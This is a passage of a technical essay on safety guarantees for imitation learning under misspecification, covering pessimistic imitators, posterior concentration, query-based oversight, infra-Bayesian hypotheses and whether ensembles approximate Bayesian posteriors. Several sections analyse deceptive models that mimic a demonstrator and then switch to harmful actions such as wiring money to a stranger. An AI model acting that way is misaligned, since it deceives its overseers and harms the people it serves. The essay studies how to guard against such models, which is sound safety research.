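P(π̂ leaves the top set within n queries) ≤ α · e^(κn) / w

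With κ = 0, this is Theorem 2. For α = 10⁻⁶, w = 0.01 and κ = 0.001, the bound is:

| Queries n | Bound on the chance that π̂ has left the top set |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 5,000 | 1.5% |
| 9,000 | 81% |
| 10,000 | none, since the formula exceeds 1 |

The protection therefore runs out after about ln(w/α)/κ queries, which is 9,210 here. Making α a thousand times smaller adds about 6,900 queries. Because the limit is on queries and not steps, the protection lasts for more steps if the imitator rarely queries. But the theorem that queries become rare assumes realizability, so there is no guarantee of this when no hypothesis matches the demonstrator.

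A rich class contains increasingly accurate approximations, and the imitator can use whichever suits the number of queries. If only one of the demonstrator's probabilities is hard to express, ten more bits make both κ and the prior weight about a thousand times smaller. With α = 10⁻⁹, this would cover a million queries at a risk of about 0.03 per cent. A person with a hundred such probabilities would need a thousand more bits for the same reduction in κ, and the weight would fall by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Misspecification of this kind becomes Christiano's problem of too little prior weight. If the class lacks the way a person makes decisions, and not just the exact numbers, extra bits may not reduce κ at all.

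Safety requires that π̂ stay in the top set and that it not give harmful actions too much probability, because the imitator gives each of its own actions at most the probability that π̂ gives it. The condition on κ limits this excess, because probabilities sum to 1, but only to about 0.1 per cent per step when κ = 0.001. An imitator that did something catastrophic with that probability at each step would almost certainly do it within 5,000 steps. The alternating example fails the second requirement because the fair coin, which never leaves the top set, gives a probability of one half to an action the demonstrator would never take.

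So π̂ must also not overestimate the probability of harmful actions. If the demonstrator would never take one of these actions, π̂ must give it a probability of zero, or one so small that the imitator's chance of ever taking it during its lifetime is negligible.

Meeting one of the two conditions makes the other harder to meet. Engineers can mix a small share of uniformly random choice into a model so that it doesn't rule out anything a person might do. In the simulated travel agency, which has 17 actions, a share of 0.1 per cent gives every action, including any harmful one, a probability of at least 1 in 17,000 at each step.

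Cohen and colleagues suggest that a good enough approximation would still keep bad events unlikely. Their suggestion covers the condition on harmful actions. The derivation adds a condition on all the demonstrator's other actions and a limit on the number of queries for which the protection lasts.

### Where the posterior goes

Statisticians have studied misspecified Bayesian learners since the 1960s, mostly to find out which model they end up with. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of models. This set contains only the correct model if there is one, but otherwise it can contain several, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on one of them.

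For example, suppose the demonstrator tosses a fair coin, and the class contains only two coins, which land heads with probability 0.4 and 0.6 and so are equally wrong. Each toss multiplies or divides the ratio of their weights by 1.5, so the ratio wanders at random. A learner that saw every toss would keep switching forever between near certainty in one coin and near certainty in the other.

With α = 10⁻⁶, the pessimistic imitator would drop the trailing coin from its top set once the other led by 35 tosses, which would take 1,225 queries on average. It would then never query again, and it would keep the remaining coin only because that coin happened to be ahead.

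Berk's later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gives conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point, again without assuming that the model is right. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that if the data are a random sample, the posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

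In this divergence the truth comes first, which is the wrong order for safety. Suppose that the clerk pays an invoice with probability 0.9, holds it with probability 0.1 and never wires money to a stranger. The class contains two models of her, both wrong:

| Model | Pay | Hold | Wire to a stranger | Divergence from clerk to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Reckless | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

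The reckless model is closer to the clerk by this measure because it predicts what she does better. The 2 per cent probability it gives to a transfer she never makes counts only slightly against it. If the two models start with equal weight, the careful one falls out of the top set at α = 10⁻⁶ after about 840 demonstrations on average. The imitator then stops querying and wires money to a stranger for one invoice in fifty, and more data would only have made it more certain of the reckless model.

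Deceptive models benefit in the same way. Under realizability, a deceptive model can at best match the true model's predictions, and it is unlikely to gain much posterior weight relative to it. Without the true model, it is compared with the best honest approximation instead. A deceptive model that predicts the clerk exactly until the thousandth invoice would by then have gained a factor of about 10¹⁶ in posterior weight relative to the careful model, enough to overcome a disadvantage of 50 bits in program length. Cohen's argument that honest models are simpler than deceptive ones would no longer be sufficient, because the honest models would also have to predict as well as the deceptive ones.

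Convergence to the closest model isn't guaranteed, even when the prior gives some weight to every neighborhood of that model. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where convergence requires further assumptions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that the problem arises even for linear models, which are among the simplest in statistics, and proposes a repair.

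These results also assume simpler data than a person produces. Kleijn and van der Vaart assume that observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Ramamoorthi and colleagues discuss a preliminary extension to observations that are independent but come from different distributions. A demonstrator who remembers, learns and gets tired produces observations that are neither independent nor identically distributed.

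### Wrong models over long episodes

Misspecification is common in practice. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways it arises. A robot's demonstrator may see things that the robot can't. A policy may use only the current situation when the demonstrator uses the whole history, as with the coins in the alternating example. A language model may be too small to represent all the text on the internet, or a small model may have to copy a much larger one.

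Rohatgi and colleagues study how the damage depends on episode length, H. The learner sees n independent episodes and picks the policy in its class that gives them the highest probability. With equal prior weights, this policy is the MAP model. Developers usually train language models in the same way, to predict text one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole episodes, which for distributions p and q is Σ(√p − √q)². It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for ones that do not overlap.

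If the class contains the true policy, the bound on the squared distance between the learner and the demonstrator doesn't depend on the episode length H. With 1,000 policies and 10,000 episodes, the squared distance is below about 0.0023 with 99 per cent probability, whether an episode has ten steps or a million. Rohatgi and colleagues show that length can matter when the true policy is missing. The best policy in the class can be within ε² of the demonstrator while the learner picks one whose squared distance is of order ε²H, growing with H until it levels off at a constant.

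An example suggests why. A clerk makes 1,000 decisions a day. One day in a thousand she works from home, where she always makes the same decision. The first policy is perfect except that on those days it gives her decision a probability of only 0.1. The second is slightly wrong about every decision, with a divergence of 0.001 nats each time:

| Policy | Average extra log loss per day | Squared Hellinger distance |
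|---|---|---|
| Perfect except on days at home | 2.3 | 0.002 |
| Slightly wrong at every step | 1.0 | 0.44 |

The first policy is far closer to the clerk over a whole day, and it goes wrong only one day in a thousand. The learner still picks the second, because the log loss adds a penalty for each of the first policy's 1,000 bad predictions on a day at home, even though they all belong to a single unusual episode.

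Rohatgi and colleagues also give an upper limit for the case where every policy gives each action at least 1/W of its true probability. This is like the condition on κ above, with W = e^κ, except that it applies to the whole class. With enough data, the learner's squared distance from the demonstrator is then at most about H · ln W / δ times that of the best policy, where δ is the chance that the limit fails. For H = 1,000, W = 100 and δ = 0.1, the factor is about 46,000, so the best policy's squared distance has to be within about 10⁻⁵ for the limit to be useful.

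Without a limit like W, there is no finite factor. If the best policy gives zero probability to even one action the demonstrator takes, its log loss is infinite, and the learner rejects it however good it is otherwise. Bayes' rule also rules out such a policy, because its posterior probability becomes zero.

The growth with H also occurs with losses other than the log loss. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can end up with a squared distance about H times that of the best policy, even with unlimited data. They note that this result is limited because the best policy in the case they construct is within 2^(−H) of the demonstrator. For H = 50 that is about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty times as much is still negligible, so the theorem doesn't show that the growth does harm. The earlier result about ε²H is more worrying because it doesn't depend on such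 tiny errors. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that methods of a different kind can avoid the growth, but these require a lot of computation.

Rohatgi and colleagues analyze a learner that keeps one policy instead of a posterior. If the class is finite and has a single policy closest to the demonstrator in KL divergence, then with enough independent episodes the posterior concentrates on that policy, which is also the one the highest-likelihood learner picks. A Bayesian imitator would therefore end up with the second policy in the example, and with no other policies left to disagree with it, nothing would trigger a query.

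## Guarantees that assume less than realizability

The pessimistic imitator failed with the alternating demonstrator because it treats agreement among its models as evidence that they are right. Other cautious learners have guarantees that don't depend on an exact model of the demonstrator, or that make weaker assumptions about the model. Each guarantee replaces realizability with another assumption, and those for imitation without an exact model hold only for tasks that restart. The strongest theorem for tasks that can't restart still requires the demonstrator's policy to be in a class given to the learner.

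### Stopping when other policies disagree

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers an imitator that trains in one environment and acts in another. Suppose the clerk moves to a new office. The learner has the invoices from the old office and records of what she did with them, but from the new office it has only the invoices that reached her desk, without her decisions. Similarly, a self-driving car might train on full sensor data in one city and have only dashcam footage, with no steering commands, from the next.

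The imitator may stop at any point in an episode, but it should rarely do so in the old environment. In the new environment, its total cost before stopping should be at most slightly higher than the demonstrator's over the same steps.

The basic algorithm, SeqRejectron, is for a deterministic demonstrator who is in the class:

1. It keeps every policy that matches all the demonstrator's recorded actions.
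2. It picks one of these as the base policy, which chooses the imitator's actions.
3. It picks a small set of the others as validators, with the help of the records from the new environment.
4. The imitator follows the base policy until some validator would act differently, and then stops.

If the old office never received an invoice in a foreign currency, the remaining policies may handle such invoices in many different ways. When one arrives and an imitator is about to pay it, a validator that would hold the invoice stops the payment.

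Using every remaining policy as a validator would be safest, but in a rich class some policy would choose differently at almost any step, so the imitator would rarely finish an episode. Goel and colleagues use a symmetry argument to show that a few validators are enough. Suppose we draw 100 policies from the same distribution, with one standing for the demonstrator and the other 99 serving as validators. On any series of invoices, each of the 100 has the same chance of being the first to depart from the base policy. So the chance that the demonstrator's stand-in departs before any of the validators is at most 1 per cent.

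Although the real demonstrator is not drawn at random, the minimax theorem of game theory extends the argument to give a way of choosing validators at random that works against every policy in the class. The number of validators depends only on the acceptable error and the required confidence, not on the length of the episodes.

With 1,000 policies and a million episodes from each environment, the resulting theorem guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the imitator stops in at most 1 per cent of episodes in the old environment, and that its extra cost in the new one is at most 5 per cent of the highest possible cost of an episode.

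Random demonstrators need a different test, because two policies can differ at every step by too little to cause alarm at any one step. The algorithm adds up the distance between the base policy and each validator over time (using half the squared Hellinger distance, as in the previous section) and stops when the total for any validator passes a threshold. The clerk's models π₁ and π₂, which assign probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 to paying, differ by about 0.106 per invoice and would reach a threshold of 2 at the nineteenth invoice. Models that assign probabilities 0.9 and 0.89 would take about 15,000 invoices.

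Randomness also increases the number of labelled examples needed for learning. Any algorithm of this kind needs on the order of 1/ε³ labelled examples to get both the stopping rate and the extra cost below ε, even if each episode has a single step.

Goel and colleagues tried the method on a simulated lunar lander. The imitator trained on 30 episodes without wind and then had to land in wind, with three validators drawn from an approximate posterior. As they raised the threshold, the rate of stopping fell to almost zero without wind and much more slowly with it. At a threshold of 2, the imitator reliably distinguished the two conditions. However, the theorem for random demonstrators gives no guarantee at that threshold, because its bound on the distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's episodes is at least three times the threshold, and that distance can't exceed 1.

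### How the guarantee degrades with misspecification

For the case where the demonstrator is outside the class, Goel and colleagues measure how far outside she is. Call the source environment M and the target environment N. For a policy π, d_M(π) is the probability that π would depart from the demonstrator's choices at least once in an episode that she carries out in M, and d_N(π) is the same probability in N. The misspecification level is

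Δ = min over π in the class of max[ d_M(π), d_N(π) ]

Suppose one policy matches the clerk all day on 99.9 per cent of days in the old office and 99 per cent in the new one. The larger of its two deviation probabilities is 0.01, so Δ is 0.01 if no other policy has a smaller maximum. Δ is zero under realizability.

Since perhaps no policy matches all the records, the algorithm takes as its base the policy that departs from them in the fewest episodes. Validators may also depart from the records, at a penalty. With K validators, a penalty rate of K and unlimited data, the stopping rate in the source environment and the extra cost in the target (as a share of the highest possible cost) are each at most

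(K + 1)Δ + 1/K

With few validators, the imitator may miss a departure, and each additional validator brings errors of its own. The best K is about 1/√Δ, which makes the limit about 2√Δ:

| Misspecification Δ | Validators K | Limit on stopping rate and on relative extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 21% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

Goel and colleagues call this graceful degradation, a fair description when compared with the pessimistic imitator, which has no guarantee once Δ is above zero. But Δ is a demanding measure because a single departure counts against the whole episode. A policy that differs from the clerk on one decision in 10,000, at random, departs at least once on 9.5 per cent of days with 1,000 decisions. The limit is then about 71 per cent. For the alternating demonstrator and a class that contains only "always A" and "always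 B", Δ is 1 and the limit guarantees nothing.

The learner also cannot determine Δ. It can estimate d_M from its records, but d_N depends on what the demonstrator did in the new environment, which the learner never observes, so even a class that fits the old office perfectly could have any value of Δ.

Finite data adds further terms to the limits. With 1,000 policies and 100 validators, keeping the extra stopping rate to 1 per cent takes about 140 billion labelled episodes. The limits hold on average over the random choice of validators. In the realizable case, the algorithm combines several sets of validators to get a high-probability guarantee, but here each extra set would add its own share of the misspecification. This version covers only deterministic demonstrators and policies, and Goel and colleagues leave computing the validators efficiently to future work.

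The same algorithm works with two different demonstrators, such as one driver in the simulator and others in the dashcam footage, as long as a single policy in the class can stay close to each of them in the environment where that person acts.

### Asking for help where mistakes are permanent

Selective imitation learns from many separate episodes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study a learner that has one history of T steps, with no restarts, in an environment where it can never leave some states once it enters them. They call the demonstrator a mentor. The learner never observes its reward, and its regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same start minus the total reward the learner earns.

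A learner cannot solve this problem without help. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, the learner can find out which is which only by trying one. Plaut and colleagues prove that with help, both the regret and the number of queries can grow more slowly than T, so the learner's average performance approaches the demonstrator's while it asks for help less and less often.

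Their central assumption is local generalization. A state is a point in a space of n dimensions, and what the demonstrator does in one state is nearly as safe in a state close by. Write μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and π* for her policy. Then for any two states s and s′,

| μ(s, π*(s)) − μ(s, π*(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

where L is a constant. A doctor who knows how to treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can usually treat a 3.1 mm spot the same way. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails unless the description of the state places the two spots far apart.

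The proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. As an example, we use 100 million steps in a one-dimensional space, with L = 1, and ignore constants and logarithms.

**From constant feedback to occasional queries.** Standard online learning algorithms see the correct action after every step, and they make few mistakes if some policy in the class is always right. Plaut and colleagues run such an algorithm but reveal the correct action to it only on randomly queried steps, here one in 100. This multiplies the limit on mistakes by 100. If the original algorithm would make one mistake, the new one makes about 100, and it uses about a million queries over 100 million steps.

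To limit the harm from its mistakes, the learner checks before each action for an earlier state, within a distance of 0.0001, in which the demonstrator answered a query with that same action. If it finds none, it asks the demonstrator. By local generalization, each remaining mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, so 100 mistakes add at most 0.01. The learner needs about 10,000 further queries per action to cover the whole space with answers.

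**From little harm to high reward.** This step doesn't change the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into a part due to worse actions and a part due to ending up in worse states, and show that the total regret is at most T + 1 times the added harm. In the example, this bound is about 1 million out of a possible 100 million.

In general, the regret and the number of queries both grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). That is less than T for every n, though in a space with many dimensions only just:

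| Dimensions n | Queries as a share of a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that initial demonstrations could improve them greatly. Their learner must also measure distances between states perfectly. This amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which they describe as a major open problem.

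The demonstrator's policy must still lie in a known class, because the first reduction needs a policy in the class that agrees with her at every step. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption realizability. The theorem uses no prior, so it assumes less about prior weight than Cohen's does. The class can be infinite, provided its VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a class is) is finite and the next state is never too predictable. But the demonstrator has to be deterministic and respond only to the current state.

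The distance check is less fragile than the rest of the proof because it doesn't use the class. Even if every policy in the class were wrong, each mistake would add at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, and the random queries would continue. But the limit on the number of mistakes would fail. If the learner were wrong at all 100 million steps, the limit on the total added chance of catastrophe would be 10,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

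Local generalization is also necessary. An earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell shows that without it, no learner can be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe, even with a mentor and a class of finite VC dimension.

### Abstaining with nobody to ask

Having a human supervise every deployed system may be impractical, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the mentor and lets the learner abstain. At each step, the learner sees an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or follows a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

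Instead of realizability, Liaw and Plaut assume that the existing policy does well on a typical input, that its reward changes gradually as inputs get further from that input, and that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. They do not use a class of demonstrator models.

They first show that a learner has to take distance into account. If the average distance of inputs from the typical input is infinite, any algorithm that always acts at the first step can have infinite expected regret. This result covers the many standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once.

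Caution isn't always enough, though. Suppose there are 1,000 steps and every input is at a distance of 1,000. As far as the learner knows, the policy could earn 1 point on every step or lose 999 on every step. A learner that never acts may give up 1,000 points, but acting even once to find out may lose 999. Liaw and Plaut prove that with inputs this unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps.

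Their algorithm achieves this for a fixed distribution of inputs. It abstains on every input outside a trusted region whose radius is the logarithm of the number of steps, or about 13.8 for a million steps. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm, then always abstains there.

The learner therefore still learns which actions are bad by taking them. With a reward that falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, it can lose about 14 points in a single trial in the trusted region. Liaw and Plaut count such losses as bad but not catastrophic, because a long enough run makes up for them. They note that their model contains no error that would be catastrophic however long the run. Actions in the model also have no effect on later inputs, so it leaves out situations that a policy creates for itself.

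### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the earlier work behind her comments on Cohen's announcement, studies a learner that consults an advisor to avoid permanent mistakes. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, the learner keeps a posterior over finitely many hypotheses about an environment with finitely many states. The advisor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The learner can then do better than its advisor. Its average regret goes to zero as it gives more weight to the distant future, although the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

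The guarantee still depends on a finite list of precise hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, relaxes this by letting a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is anywhere in the set. The learner chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set, without assigning probabilities to the distributions in it.

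Suppose a learner earns 1 point for correctly guessing what the clerk does with an invoice, nothing for a wrong guess, and 0.7 points for asking her. One hypothesis is that she pays with a probability that may change from one invoice to the next for any reason but stays between 0.8 and 1. Guessing "pay" then earns at least 0.8 points on average, so the learner guesses. If the range were 0.5 to 1, guessing might earn only 0.5 on average, and the learner would ask.

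The guarantee of 0.8 points covers clerks whom no ordinary hypothesis class contains, such as one whose exact probabilities no program can compute, or one who adjusts her probabilities after reading the learner's forecasts. The learner can also predict some of a clerk's actions and leave others open. With the hypothesis "she takes A on odd steps and may do anything on even steps", it would act on odd steps and ask on even ones. The fair-coin hypothesis, by contrast, had to assign a probability for every step.

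Suppose the pessimistic imitator uses a set like this, in which the clerk pays with probability 0.8 to 1, holds otherwise, and never wires money to a stranger. The lowest probabilities are 0.8 for payment and 0 for the other two actions, so the imitator pays with probability 0.8 and queries with probability 0.2. As long as the real clerk stays within the set, the imitator never gives any action other than querying more probability than she does, so it never wires money to a stranger.

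The drawback is that the imitator keeps querying one invoice in five forever. The hypothesis allows her probabilities to vary freely within the range, so past invoices can't narrow it. A wider set is more likely to contain the truth but leads to more queries, and a set that allows everything leads to a query at every step.

Learning which of several sets is right is also harder than ordinary updating. This hypothesis allows any probability from 0.8 to 1 that the clerk pays an invoice, so when the clerk pays one, there is no single number to multiply the hypothesis's weight by. It is unclear whether anyone has published an infra-Bayesian theorem about imitation. The example gives safety only because it starts with a set that contains the clerk, and an imitation theorem would have to show how a learner can find such a set without making too many queries.

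### Correcting the imitator on its own mistakes

For tasks that restart, DAgger (short for data aggregation) has offered a way to do without realizability since 2011. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in the same paper that restated the quadratic bound on compounding error. The learner runs its current policy for an episode, and the demonstrator then marks what she would have done in the situations that came up. The learner adds these labels to its data, updates its policy and tries again, so it trains on the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

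In 2022, Li and Zhang, in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, worked out what this approach can achieve when no policy in the class matches the demonstrator. Their starting point is a known bound. For episodes of H steps, the learner's expected extra cost per episode is at most

H · ( μ · bias + average regret )

Here μ is the most a single wrong action can add to an episode's cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. The bias measures how often the best policy in the class disagrees with the demonstrator, in the worst mixture of situations the learner's policies could produce. It is zero under realizability. The average regret compares the learner's mistakes during training with those of the best single policy in hindsight.

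Suppose each of the clerk's 1,000 daily decisions costs between 0 and 1, and the bias is 0.001. If she can recover from any mistake at a cost of μ = 2, the bias adds at most 2 to the day's cost. If one mistake can ruin all her later decisions, μ can be 1,000 and the limit rises to 1,000, the cost of getting every decision wrong. So the method removes the quadratic growth only for tasks where recovering from a mistake adds little cost.

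It also requires the average regret to go to zero, which Li and Zhang prove can be impossible for a learner that always runs a policy from its class. For example, an episode might have ten steps and two actions, A and B, with a demonstrator who starts with A. Taking A first leads to a room where she would always choose B, and taking B first leads to a room where she would always choose A. The class contains only "always A" and "always B".

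"Always A" is right at the first step and wrong at the other nine, and "always B" is wrong at all ten, so the learner gets at least 90 per cent of its actions wrong whichever policy it runs. Each policy mostly agrees with the demonstrator only in the situations that the other one creates. But across all the situations that the learner's runs produce, at least one of the two policies disagrees with the demonstrator at most half the time. The regret is therefore at least 0.4 per step, however many episodes the learner has.

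Li and Zhang avoid this problem by having the learner draw a new policy at every step of an episode instead of once at the start. In the example, taking A with probability 5/9 at each step brings the regret to zero. For the general case, they give an algorithm whose average regret falls below ε after on the order of 1/ε² rounds and 1/ε² answers from the demonstrator. A second algorithm needs only about 1/ε rounds, which helps when answers come back in batches. They also show that efficient algorithms in this framework probably cannot compete with the best policy for each round separately.

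Zero regret is a weak form of safety. The learner in the example still gets half its actions wrong, and it has no regret only because no policy in the class does better. DAgger's learner also has to carry out its mistaken actions before anyone corrects them, so the method doesn't suit tasks where mistakes are permanent.

### How accurate the class has to be

A learner that can abstain still needs a good hypothesis class. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) gives a precise version of this claim for binary classification of independent examples, where the learner may request a label at a penalty.

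The learner keeps every function in its class that fits the labels so far well enough, and looks at the range of probabilities of "yes" that these functions give for a new example. If the whole range lies close to one half, it abstains, because a guess would be little better than a coin toss. Otherwise, it predicts the more likely label if the range lies on one side of one half, and asks for the label if not. When the class contains the true probabilities, the number of labels the learner needs grows only with a power of the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the target error. Without abstention, it can need about 1/ε² labels, or a million for an error of 0.001.

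Zhu then assumes only that some function in the class is within a fixed distance of the true probability for every example. A more tolerant version of the algorithm keeps nearly the same guarantee, but only if this distance is no larger than the target error ε. If the best function can be off by 1 per cent, the theorem gives no guarantee for a target error of 0.1 per cent. Zhu notes that an algorithm by Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) works without this condition but is not computationally efficient.

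The result concerns classification, so it doesn't transfer directly to an imitator whose actions affect what it sees next. It still suggests that the safety case would be hard to make, because using a bound of this kind to keep an event's probability at one in a billion would require a class accurate to about one in a billion.

| Approach | What it assumes | Guarantee | Are resets needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
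| Selective imitation (Goel and colleagues) | Some policy matches a deterministic demonstrator throughout an episode with probability at least 1 − Δ, in both environments | Average stopping rate and relative extra cost of order √Δ, plus terms that shrink with data | Yes |
| Asking a mentor (Plaut and colleagues) | Her policy is in a known class, and similar states allow similar actions | Regret and queries both grow more slowly than T | No |
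| Abstaining without a mentor (Liaw and Plaut) | The existing policy does well on typical inputs, and its reward changes gradually | Regret grows more slowly than T for a fixed input distribution | No, but actions can't affect later inputs |
| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | Finitely many hypotheses and states, and an advisor who takes only safe actions | Average regret goes to zero as the future gains weight | No |
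| Infra-Bayesianism (Kosoy and Appel) | The truth falls inside one of the sets | A worst-case expected score within the set; unclear for imitation | Depends on the task |
| Online imitation with mixed policies (Li and Zhang) | Some policy in the class rarely disagrees with the demonstrator, and mistakes are cheap to repair | Average regret against the best policy in the class goes to zero | Yes |
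| Classification with abstention (Zhu) | Some function is within ε of the true probabilities | Error of about ε, up to further factors, with few labels | Not applicable, since examples are independent |

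## Whether trained networks and ensembles behave like a posterior

Vanessa Kosoy's answer to Hubinger was that any effective learning algorithm, including gradient descent, should approximate Bayesian inference. For neural networks, that could mean three different things:

- Gradient descent arrives at each function about as often as a Bayesian posterior would.
- An ensemble of trained networks contains every model that the posterior treats as plausible.
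- A single network can learn to output the Bayes mixture from the data in its context.

The pessimistic imitator is safe only while the true model is in its top set, so its safety depends on the claim about ensembles, but most of the evidence is about the other two claims.

### How often gradient descent finds each function

In practice, engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the network's error from a small random batch of data at each step, so the parameters follow a partly random path. Two papers relate this randomness to Bayesian inference. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) considers SGD with a constant step size, where the parameters first move towards an optimum and then bounce around near it. With the right settings, the distribution of their values during this second phase approximates a posterior. *A Bayesian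 Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes a closer match that would hold if the noise were equally strong in every direction and never changed. SGD would then follow Langevin dynamics, a random process that samples from the posterior at the right temperature.

Samples from around a single optimum are of limited use to a cautious imitator, because the honest model may lie near a different one. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, started every network afresh. They also compared functions instead of parameters, since many settings of the parameters produce the same behavior. Their tasks had two possible labels, and two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same label to every example in a test set. For each task, the researchers did three things:

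1. They gave a network random parameters, trained it until it labelled the whole training set correctly, and recorded its labels for the test set.
2. They repeated this for 10,000 to a million networks and counted how often each function came up.
3. They estimated how often each function would come up if they drew parameters at random and kept only those that fit the training set.

The estimate in step 3 is a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the distribution of untrained networks. Almost no random network fits a training set, so they calculated this posterior with neural network Gaussian processes, which Kosoy had suggested as a way to measure confidence.

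The two sets of frequencies were close for three kinds of network, several variants of SGD, and data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. Among the functions that fit the training set, posterior probabilities differed by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A tiny fraction of functions, simple ones with few errors on the test set, dominated both distributions. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalize well mainly because random parameters already tend to produce such functions, and that SGD adds little bias of its own. Smaller differences remained. For example, switching to another variant of SGD measurably changed the frequencies.

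This is good evidence for Kosoy's view as a first approximation, at least for small networks, but it is unclear whether the same holds for large language models. The calculated posterior is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences when they approximated the posterior of finite networks with Monte Carlo sampling.

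The experiments provide little evidence about deceptive models. A million trained networks will probably not include a function that training produces once in a billion runs. The experiments also treat two networks as the same function if they agree on the test set. If that set held only the clerk's first 99 invoices, the true model π₁ and the deceptive model π₃, which wires money to a stranger from the hundredth invoice onwards, would count as the same function.

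Even if gradient descent sampled perfectly from the posterior, training would produce π₃ with probability 2/7 in the original clerk example, because π₁ outweighs π₃ by 5 to 2 after 99 invoices. An imitator that samples its action from the Bayes mixture has the same 29 per cent risk of making a transfer. Reducing that risk requires more than one network.

### What an ensemble would have to contain

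An imitator could train several networks, act when they agree, and otherwise ask the clerk. If training samples from the posterior, the probability that five networks would all be π₃ is about 0.2 per cent. In the version with swapped weights, where the posterior odds favour π₃ by 5 to 2, that probability is 19 per cent, and getting it below 1 per cent takes 14 networks.

An ensemble this small is enough only because the true model has a large share of the posterior. Suppose instead that its share is one in a million and a single deceptive model has the rest. The top set at α = 10⁻⁷ contains both models, so the pessimistic imitator queries the demonstrator as soon as they disagree. An ensemble sampled at random from the posterior would need 4.6 million networks for a 99 per cent chance of including the true model, because nearly every member would be a copy of the deceptive one.

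A few functions dominated in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that real ensembles would have this problem. Networks' preference for simple functions helps them generalize, but it also makes retraining a poor way to find rare alternatives.

These experiments also help explain Abram Demski's worry that all the runs in an ensemble would succeed or fail together. Runs from different random starting points are independent samples, but the architecture, data and training method determine the distribution they come from. If the true model has probability 10⁻³⁰ under that distribution, a thousand runs will almost certainly miss it.

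Better sampling wouldn't solve this, because even exact samples repeat models in proportion to their weight. Finding a model with one-millionth of the weight would still take millions of samples. *Looking at the posterior* (2022) describes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the basis of the most accurate approximations. The method treats the network's parameters as the position of a particle rolling over a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability, and occasionally gives the particle a random push. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) focuses on this method because its samples become exact in the long run. The method needs intensive computation even for a 20-layer image network, and *Looking at the posterior* uses an ensemble as a substitute.

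Researchers could estimate how much an ensemble is missing with a standard statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate. Under this rule, the chance that the next trained network computes a new function is about equal to the share of networks so far whose function has appeared only once. If 300 of 10,000 networks each compute a function that no other network in the ensemble computes, the next network has about a 3 per cent chance of computing a new one. The estimate covers only functions that training can reach, and it counts functions as different only if they differ on the test set.

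Robots that query when their models disagree have so far worked under easier conditions. Menda and colleagues' experiment and the lunar lander simulation both allowed restarts, so a plausible model missing from the ensemble could ruin only one episode at a time. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues list Menda's system and a 2017 driving system by Zhang and Cho among earlier learners that ask for help, and point out that only the pessimistic imitator has a proof that, with high probability, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does.

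That imitator is intractable to compute, and Cohen and colleagues regard finding a tractable approximation as an open problem. They think an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible they are "reluctant to endorse this" without a strong argument that the ensemble "covers all the relevant modes of the posterior". A mode is a separate peak of the posterior, such as the honest models or one family of deceptive ones. If no member of the ensemble came from the honest peak, the members could all agree on a harmful action. Cohen and colleagues also say that no state-of-the-art language model is trained in a way that reflects pessimistic imitation, and they hope for a major industry effort to produce one.

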